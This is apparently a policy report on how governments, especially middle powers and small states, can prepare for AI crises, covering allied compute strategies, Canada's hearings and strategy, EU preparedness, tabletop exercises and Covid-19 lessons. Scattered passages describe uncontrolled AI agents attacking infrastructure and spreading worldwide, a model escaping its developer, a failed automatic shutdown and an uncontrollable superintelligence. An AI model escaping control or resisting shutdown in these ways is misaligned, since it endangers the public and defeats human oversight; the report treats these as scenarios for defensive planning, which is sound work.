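Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to build enough shared capacity in industrial AI to have a choice of suppliers. It would focus on uses such as power grids and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years. Governments would help by promising to buy the results. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1 per cent would give suppliers €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had launch customers and a company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had neither and produced no rival to the American companies.

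American pressure could split such a coalition. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had backed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, ruled out joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The main target was apparently a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a coalition of allies. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter.

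Leicht's fallback is for allied democracies to build their own frontier model. This would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce about $35 trillion a year, so they could pay for it with less than 0.4 per cent of their income each year.

Money would be easier to get than American chips and coding agents. Leicht estimates that the project would need about 3 million advanced chips, six times as many as the five European gigafactories planned in late 2025 were meant to hold. Nvidia would probably like to sell them, but the US government could forbid it. The project would also need American coding agents at the start, because its engineers would work much more slowly without them. Publishing the finished model would provoke Washington further. Leicht told 80,000 Hours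 that American companies would then have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

Leicht doubts that governments will carry out the project. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises Leicht's essay setting out the project but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The price of independence from American AI doesn't justify doing nothing, because a country that can't afford it still needs to know which hospitals would stop working without American AI.

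| Strategy | What it requires | Who can't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Control a bottleneck (Leicht) | An industry that AI makes more valuable | Countries that mainly sell office services, such as the Philippines |
| Trade compute for access (Leicht, Forethought) | Spare electricity, fast permits, capital | Countries with full grids or slow approvals |
| Demand equal terms (Forethought) | Something Washington needs, and a believable alternative | States that depend on American protection |
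| Align (Chatham House) | Assets to bargain with, and trust in the patron | Countries that reject one superpower's terms |
| Hedge (Chatham House) | Skilled staff to run several systems | Poor countries, and those under immediate threat |
| Build shared capacity (Brookings) | Several hundred billion dollars and binding orders | Any country alone |
| Build an allied frontier model (Leicht) | $500 billion, 3 million chips, American tolerance | Any country alone |

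### Singapore, Estonia and New Zealand

Small states such as Singapore (about 6 million people), New Zealand (a little over 5 million) and Estonia (under 1.4 million) usually lack the large market, major industry or G7 seat that Canada, Japan and Germany can bargain with. They could join another country's project. If partners contributed in proportion to the size of their economies, Estonia's share of Leicht's allied model would be only about $160 million a year, but Estonia would have almost no say in how the other partners ran it.

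These three countries have made useful preparations of their own, although most of these preparations have little to do with AI. Estonia's are the most complete. Its Emergency Act of 2017 lists vital services, including electricity, payments and digital identification, and requires each provider to assess what could interrupt the service and write a continuity plan. Providers must also reduce their dependence on outside services and information systems, for instance by duplicating equipment or arranging alternatives. These duties apply whatever the cause of the interruption. An Estonian bank that screened payments with an American model would therefore probably have to plan for losing it, without any new AI law, although the regulator would still have to think to ask about it.

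Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia also keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that has legal protection similar to an embassy's. The copies are meant to survive an attack that destroys the servers at home. The government could store an open-weight model there as a backup at modest extra cost.

Chatham House cites Singapore as an example of a small country that can afford to hedge. The government funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asia, whose developers have built versions on open models from Google and Alibaba. If either company stopped publishing its models, the developers would still have the version built on the other's. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, issued in January 2026, advises companies to limit what agents can access and to decide which actions need human approval. Those measures could make an agent's escape less damaging,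 but the guidance is voluntary.

Since April 2025, Singapore has paid people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Only those who earned S$5,000 a month or less qualify, so many of the professionals most exposed to AI would get nothing. The government could raise the income limit in a crisis much faster than it could build a new scheme.

New Zealand's AI strategy of July 2025 mainly aims to persuade firms to use AI. The government chose to rely on existing laws and adopt foreign models rather than build its own, which makes sense for a small country. Its emergency law may be more useful in a crisis. The Civil Defence Emergency Management Act of 2002, which the government has since moved to replace, includes "technological failure" as a possible cause of an emergency, so ministers using that definition would not have to argue about whether a failed AI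 system qualified.

None of these documents is an AI crisis plan, but each country could add AI to arrangements that already work, and doing so would cost far less than any strategy in the table.

### Canada's hearings

Canada has debated preparation more openly than most countries. On 26 January 2026, Tessari L'Allié presented the white paper's recommendations to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, and members from two opposition parties questioned him about them.

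Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. He suggested that the first priority might have to be harms that had already happened, such as sexual deepfakes of children and chatbots advising vulnerable people to kill themselves. Tessari L'Allié agreed that governments should deal with these harms, but conceded that they did not by themselves justify a whole-of-government response. He sees them as early signs of what more capable systems will do.

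Barrett's objection is weak unless the plan is expensive. Some of the work also helps with both current harms and future crises. A regulator with engineers who understand chatbots can investigate a suicide case this year and advise on a runaway agent the next. But rehearsing the shutdown of a data centre doesn't help a child depicted in a deepfake, so MPs would still have to choose between some measures.

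Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked whether strengthening Canada's defences was ultimately "a losing strategy" if AI kept getting more powerful. Tessari L'Allié said yes. Once AI could thwart all its plans, Canada couldn't defend itself without help, and neither could the United States, China or Russia. But he still saw a reason to prepare. Because every country is vulnerable, he thinks they will eventually have to cooperate, and Canada can have draft treaties ready for when they do.

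By March he had changed his requests. Appearing beside Duvenaud, he dropped the national conversation from the main list and asked for an immediate moratorium in Canada on the latest AI agents, better monitoring of agents on Canadian networks, protocols for containing and shutting them down, and joint exercises. The last three would supply much of the operational detail that the white paper lacked. The moratorium is a much weaker proposal because it would take useful tools away from Canadian firms without stopping a criminal abroad from sending an agent into a Canadian hospital's network.

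### Canada's national strategy

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) came out in early June, days before Anthropic's models went offline. It contains no crisis plan. The word "emergency" appears only in connection with hospitals, and the strategy mentions AI incidents only in part of one sentence, about the value of monitoring and reporting them. The government does promise to work with frontier developers and other countries to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats.

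The main aim of Canada's strategy is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) supports that priority, arguing that middle powers can win the race to adapt frontier AI to government and industry. But if the target is met with foreign models, five times as many firms could in a single evening lose a tool they depend on. The strategy addresses this risk over the longer term. Canadian-controlled data centres are supposed to provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, about 15 per cent of the 5.5 gigawatts that Canada's commercial users are expected to need.

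The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets $50 million to track new risks, do research and test models. A programme to help artists use AI gets the same amount, and regional programmes to speed up adoption get ten times as much. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* puts the British institute's funding at £100 million and the EU AI Office's at €46 million. Canada's $50 million is worth roughly £27 million or €31 million, though the three budgets may cover different periods. Over five years, the Canadian money would pay for about 40 specialists at $250,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing. A team of that size could interpret other countries' tests and advise ministers, but it could not test every frontier model itself.

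The government promises workers up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements, mostly for young people, and expects AI adoption to create 250,000 jobs by 2031. It will track AI's effects on the labour market, but the strategy sets no threshold for starting extra income support.

| White paper's recommendation | Canada's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pivot, with a permanent task force under the prime minister | Not in the strategy. An AI minister leads, and a 28-member expert group advised on the text |
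| Spearhead the global response | A technology alliance with Germany, the Paris declaration and Carney's proposed stability board. None of them would pause development |
| Build resilience at home | A planned supercomputer, work on labelling AI content and cooperation on cyber threats. Nothing in the strategy on replacing lost income tax |
| Hold a national conversation | More than 11,000 submissions before the strategy. No nationwide hearings planned on human-level AI |

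Canada's strategy follows the white paper most closely on resilience, where the advice also served the government's industrial aims. The biggest gap is in command, although a task force would have cost very little. The strategy cites a survey in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but the government treats this mainly as a lack of trust and training.

The union federation NUPGE also criticised the strategy. It thinks the government assumes that AI will meet the high expectations for it, and wants Canada to prepare for "all possible scenarios", including one in which AI disappoints. It adds that Canadian ownership may not keep data from foreign governments, because the US CLOUD Act can compel any company with an American presence to produce data it stores abroad. NUPGE and Tessari L'Allié disagree about how AI will develop, but both object to basing the strategy on a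 single forecast.

### Should Europe commission a report first?

Negele, Juijn and colleagues recommend that the EU study the problem before it acts. Their paper was published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026. They think human-level AI, or AGI, could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

They judge Europe unprepared in three respects. First, its institutions don't follow frontier AI closely enough. Second, its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and it hosted little of the world's AI computing capacity. Third, its policies are spread across several parts of the Commission and 27 national governments, and decisions on tax and much of foreign policy require unanimous votes. One government can therefore hold up a response, as Hungary did in 2022 when it vetoed an €18 billion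 aid package for Ukraine.

Negele and colleagues propose an "AGI Preparedness Report", which the European Commission's president would order from a politically prominent and technically credible author. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions and societies can adapt, and how it can help keep the world stable. They want the report finished within six months and then presented to national leaders.

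They give three reasons for waiting. Hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could prove a bad investment if the technology changed. AGI would affect so many policies at once that governments need a shared set of assumptions. And the right choices depend on technical details that politicians don't yet understand. They also acknowledge that reports can have little effect. A year after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

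Governments have good reason to want a report before investing in gigafactories, but little reason to wait for one before compiling contact lists. If the Commission had ordered a report when the paper first appeared, it would have been due in June 2026, the month Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest models. Officials could have found out which European hospitals used those models without a 100-page analysis. The Centre for Future Generations has itself published *AI Preparedness*, which offers twenty policy options chosen to work across five futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to AI that improves itself. Governments could start on such options while someone else wrote the report.

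In June, Juijn still described Europe as "very unprepared", according to *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The paper's range of dates may also be too late, since Patel's forecast of expert-level AI by 2030 falls at the very start of it.

### What a small state can do alone

The measures in this table assume a country of a few million people with a competent civil service and no frontier developer.

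| Alone | With partners | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| List essential services and the AI models they use | Test frontier models before release | Build a frontier model |
| Name a lead agency and someone who answers at night | Get early warnings from developers and better-informed governments | Stop a training run abroad |
| Make banks, hospitals and utilities keep a fallback and report intrusions within hours | Share engineers who can respond to an incident | Recall open-weight models that people have downloaded |
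| Prepare benefits software and a legal trigger for extra support | Negotiate guaranteed access to models, or buy chips in bulk | Defend itself against a hostile system far more capable than people |
| Keep an open-weight model running for a few services | Host talks between the great powers | Prevent a conflict between the United States and China |

Everything in the left-hand column needs officials' time more than money, and most of it would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack or power cut. The measures in the middle column depend on other governments' goodwill, so those agreements need to state in writing who gets help first. Some measures belong further left for larger countries. Canada could test a few models by itself, while Estonia would do better to pay for a share of another country's institute.

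The futility argument holds for the items in the right-hand column, which a small state can influence only through treaties. Having its own plan could help with those too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that states write domestic contingency plans for advanced AI and publish how they would act abroad. Under one version of such a treaty, limits on AI development would loosen only after every signatory had submitted a report on its preparations. A country that had completed the items in the left-hand column would already have most of that report written.

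## What exercises and past emergencies show about planning

No government has yet had to use a national AI crisis plan, so the evidence on how well planning works comes from exercises and from real disasters of other kinds. Covid-19 is the most useful of those disasters because researchers had scored almost every country's preparedness a few months before it began.

### How a tabletop exercise works

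RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises on AI. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They play the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options drafted by their fictional staff and agree on advice to the president. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players reconsider their advice. Some sessions end with the players working out what the government could have done beforehand. A notetaker records what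 they argued about and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

Ordinary organisations can run simpler exercises using the Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), which includes printable briefings, discussion prompts and a template for recording next steps. Its scenarios cover problems such as unclear accountability and unreliable suppliers, and participants don't need to be AI experts. A hospital could adapt it to practise working without the AI model that sorts its referrals.

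A tabletop exercise is good at exposing confusion between people, such as two ministers each thinking they are in charge, or nobody having the developer's phone number. It can't show how likely a crisis is, because its designers chose the scenario. It also doesn't test equipment. Players who order a shutdown usually assume it works, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026. A live drill, in which staff actually stop a model, would have had a much better chance of finding that fault.

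The RAND sessions are also weak evidence that planning helps, because they did not compare teams that had a plan with teams that had none. The organisers set out to learn which capabilities and plans the players lacked, so they were almost certain to find some. Smith and colleagues intend to give some future players ready-made plans to criticise, or the ability to trace an attack quickly, which would come closer to testing whether preparation helps. A government could test this more directly by giving its draft plan to half the teams in an exercise and timing how long each team takes to reach a decision.

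### What players did in invented AI crises

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. Before they knew the cause, the players favoured incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if an AI agent was acting alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres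 and protecting military communications.

Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same session, so the results mostly show how analysts think a government should behave.

Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had more senior players, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises together. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had backed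 and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT.

Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't tell what to protect first, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers.

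Some of the most useful preparations have little to do with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercise sessions with 119 players, who faced a pandemic after someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much against a natural virus. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people trying to misuse them.

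The American and European players asked for similar things, including independent experts, working contacts with companies and a plan for talking to the public. RAND helped to design all these exercises and used much the same format, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the exercises had been designed independently.

The US government held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024. More than 50 experts, including staff from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, spent four hours on an undisclosed incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The US cyber agency CISA lists two such exercises in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These exercises led to a January 2025 guide on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security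 incidents. Companies also plan by themselves for the aftermath of a disaster, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). A government that rehearses only with cooperative companies may be unprepared for executives who mainly want to protect their firms.

Most of these exercises involve one sudden event. In *Can wargaming help*, Natalia Zwarts and Palicka suggest rehearsing several problems at once: AI-enhanced ransomware paralyses Britain's health service, deepfakes spread lies about the government's response, and a foreign power manipulates the market for critical minerals. A scenario like this would test whether one command team can handle problems that several ministries are responsible for.

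### Scenario studies

Scenario studies explore possible futures without asking participants to make decisions under time pressure. For one such study, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day on 26 March 2025. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

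Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three unknowns: how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The workshop covered five of the 30 combinations. In the mildest, AI stops improving, and in the worst, there is a superintelligence that nobody can control. The other three involve AI just short of human level, competing superintelligences that people can control, and a single superintelligence controlled by one company or government.

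Participants who assumed that AI progress had stalled still expected serious trouble, because AI's spread through the economy would create shared points of failure. When the group imagined a superintelligence controlled from the United States, several participants named nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide. Several also wanted governments to start writing emergency plans.

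Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the possible policies into two groups. "No regrets" measures, such as better incident monitoring, help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as the ability to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere, prevent the worst outcome in a particular future. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota want them to start on both as soon as possible because AI could advance suddenly.

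They call the costs relatively modest but don't estimate them. One of their no-regrets measures is to encourage wide use of reliable AI, but a government could well regret that if it lost access to foreign models. The workshop seems to have had little influence on Canada's emergency planning, since the national strategy published 14 months later contains no crisis plan.

Job losses have had less attention. In July 2026, 46 people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to work through two scenarios, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. The organisation's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes both. In the "Fast" scenario, jobs disappear sooner than new ones appear and before tax and benefit systems can adapt. In the "Slow" scenario, more people end up in insecure or part-time work,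 but unemployment never rises enough to prompt a response. The "Slow" scenario resembles what has happened to young American workers so far, so a finance ministry that rehearsed only for mass layoffs would leave out the more familiar problem.

Events have already overtaken one early study, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). Wasil, Smith and colleagues wrote three scenarios for it rather than holding an exercise. In the first, a model escapes its developer's control; in the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights; in the third, an open-weight model helps people make biological weapons. They asked whether the US government would notice each danger, pass the warning upwards and respond in time, and found gaps at every stage. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test did not have to report it, and a junior official who heard about it might not know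 whom to tell.

Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by AI security experts, inspectors based inside companies, and emergency drills. They hoped to strengthen federal reporting rules that came from a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's reporting law and the voluntary testing framework of June 2026 have since filled only part of the gap.

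The Hugging Face breach in July was the kind of escape that Wasil and colleagues had feared. They expected a developer's own staff to be among the first to notice one, but Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. Interviews at OpenAI that week would probably not have revealed the attack.

### Did prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. They gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. By the end of 2020, before vaccines had made much difference, both had recorded more than 1,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people. South Korea, which came ninth, had recorded fewer than 20 per million,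 and New Zealand, which came 35th, had recorded about five.

Early studies found no benefit from high scores. Abbey and colleagues (2020, *PLOS ONE*) concluded that the index did not predict how well 36 mostly rich countries had responded. In comparisons that included poorer countries, countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Much of that pattern was misleading, because Covid-19 mainly killed old people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. They also test more and record deaths more completely, so a country with few laboratories could look successful because it had missed most of its cases.

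Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to correct for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusting them for age and national income. Countries with higher scores then did better, but the result did not hold with excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index.

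A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 infection or fatality rates. However, countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent.

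The scores may therefore have had some value, but it was small enough to depend on whose death estimates researchers used. The index mostly measured laws, laboratories and written plans, so these studies could not show whether leaders used them.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry found in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. Officials assumed they could not stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they planned to treat the sick and cope with the deaths. They did little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine on the scale that Covid-19 required.

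British officials also rehearsed a flu pandemic in October 2016, in a three-day exercise called Cygnus that involved about 950 people. It produced 22 recommendations, but the government had completed only eight by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. A smaller exercise in 2016, called Alice, dealt with MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Alice drew attention to quarantine and protective equipment, but officials did not change their main strategy.

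South Korea learned from its failures in the 2015 MERS outbreak, which infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading. Afterwards it gave the national disease agency more authority and a 24-hour operations centre, trained more investigators and built more isolation rooms. New laws let officials trace patients through phone and bank card records and approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency.

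On 17 December 2019, South Korean disease experts rehearsed what they would do if a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. Within weeks they faced almost exactly that. Officials met test manufacturers in late January and approved the first commercial test on 4 February.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of planning. South Korea's previous outbreak was also a coronavirus, so much of its preparation happened to suit the next disease, and people there readily wore masks. The plan also had gaps. When cases surged in the city of Daegu, more than 2,000 patients waited at home for hospital beds, and some died there. The government responded by moving patients with mild cases into converted dormitories, and South Korea's advantage came partly from correcting mistakes quickly in this way.

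### Which preparations carried over

The most useful preparations did not depend on predicting which disease would come. South Korea's operations centre gave officials a command structure they had practised using. The US government learned from a 2019 influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, that its agencies were confused about who was in charge, and the same confusion returned in 2020. It also had a 69-page guide to emerging diseases, written in 2016, which the next administration did not follow. In an AI emergency, officials who have rehearsed with the person a developer has on call at night are therefore likely to be more useful than a long document.

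Spare capacity built for one emergency helped in another when it was flexible. In the Covid-19 pandemic, South Korean laboratories could switch to a new test, but Britain's stockpile of protective equipment, bought for influenza, had no gowns. An AI reserve should similarly include engineers who can move between problems, not just tools for shutting down one company's models.

Data helped South Korea find infected people, but officials published patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to identify some of them. An AI plan mostly needs information that is less personal, such as which hospitals use which model. Collecting it before an emergency gives a government time to set privacy limits.

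Trust is hardest to build during an emergency. Ministers who told people to stop using a popular AI service, or told banks to slow payments, would depend on voluntary cooperation. A government that had concealed an earlier incident would probably get less cooperation.

Detailed scripts worked worst when the emergency differed from the one planned for. Britain had a strategy for a flu virus whose spread it could not stop, but no good alternative when a different kind of virus arrived. An AI plan could fail in the same way if it assumed that the developer would cooperate or that every intrusion had a human attacker behind it.

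Scripts may be even less reliable for AI. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Akash Wasil argues that AI policy can borrow drills, clear roles and direct access to the president from the White House pandemic office created after Covid-19. But he points out that scientists understand viruses far better than frontier models, and that AI threats vary more. A government could therefore run the same command team through exercises on a runaway model, a foreign cut-off and a wave of layoffs, and keep the procedures that worked in all three.

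### When a plan pays for itself

The earlier break-even calculation treated preparation as a single purchase. In practice, a government pays every year for staff, exercises and backup systems. An annual plan pays for itself on average if

p > c / (r × L)

where the chance p and the cost c are now yearly figures, and L and r are still the loss and the share of it averted.

Suppose a plan costs $50 million a year and averts 5 per cent of the loss from a shock. If the shock would cost $10 billion, the plan saves $500 million when it happens, so the plan pays for itself if the annual chance of the shock is above 10 per cent. If the shock would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 1 per cent. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table shows how much the threshold depends on r.

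| Share of the loss averted | Threshold for a $10 billion loss | Threshold for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% a year | 5% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year | 1% a year |
| 20% | 2.5% a year | 0.25% a year |

A 10 per cent annual chance of a loss larger than WannaCry caused worldwide means a chance of about 41 per cent over five years, which is a lot to assume. Even people who expect AI to advance slowly might accept an annual chance of 1 per cent, because it means only about 5 per cent over five years.

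A smaller plan can be easier to justify. If a contact list, an official on call and two exercises a year cost $5 million and averted only 1 per cent of a $10 billion loss, the plan would break even at a 5 per cent chance of that loss, half the threshold for the $50 million plan.

The formula omits the cost of false alarms. Suppose the plan leads officials to shut down a harmless service once every five years, at a cost of $100 million each time. That adds an average of $20 million a year and raises the threshold for the $10 billion loss from 10 to 14 per cent. The formula also omits benefits in other emergencies. If the same staff and backups saved $20 million a year in ordinary cyberattacks, that saving alone would lower the threshold from 10 to 6 per cent. The formula doesn't put a value on deaths or account for the several years the government may pay for the plan before it works.

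The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows r, the share of the loss that a plan would avert. Researchers could compare nearly 200 countries after Covid-19 and still disagreed about whether preparedness had helped. There are no comparable data for AI. A planner can average optimistic and pessimistic guesses, but r probably falls as the shock gets bigger. If the plan averted 5 per cent of a $10 billion loss but only 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion one, it would save $500 million either way, and the threshold would stay at 10 per cent. Large hypothetical losses therefore don't automatically justify a plan.

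### False reassurance

A plan can do harm if it makes leaders feel safer than they are. On 26 February 2020, President Trump told reporters about the Johns Hopkins study that rated the United States the best prepared country for an epidemic. Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, later told the UK's Covid inquiry that officials had assured him the country's plans were among the best in the world. Ministers might similarly allow a riskier AI model into hospitals because they believed they could contain any accident, and a developer could cite the government's plan as a reason to release the model.

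A little overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of a weak plan. If the annual chance of a $10 billion shock is 20 per cent, the $50 million plan averts an average of $100 million in losses a year, for a net gain of $50 million. If overconfidence raised that chance to 20.5 per cent, the extra losses would be $47.5 million a year, cancelling nearly all of that gain. With a plan that averted 20 per cent of the loss, overconfidence would have to raise the chance by more than four percentage points before the country was worse off.

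Governments with plans can become complacent, which is a good reason to test the plans harder and claim less for them. It doesn't justify having no plan, because governments without plans can be complacent too, and they have no exercise results from which to learn that they are wrong. The European exercises were well designed to expose complacency, because the second turn took away the leverage that officials had relied on in the first.

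Governments can also make it harder to mistake a written plan for readiness. After each exercise, they could publish the weaknesses that are safe to disclose, name an official responsible for fixing each one and set a deadline. An auditor who doesn't report to that official could then check the fixes and call the plan's emergency contacts unannounced at night. If Britain had done this after Cygnus, ministers would have known before 2020 that most of the exercise's recommendations were still unfinished.
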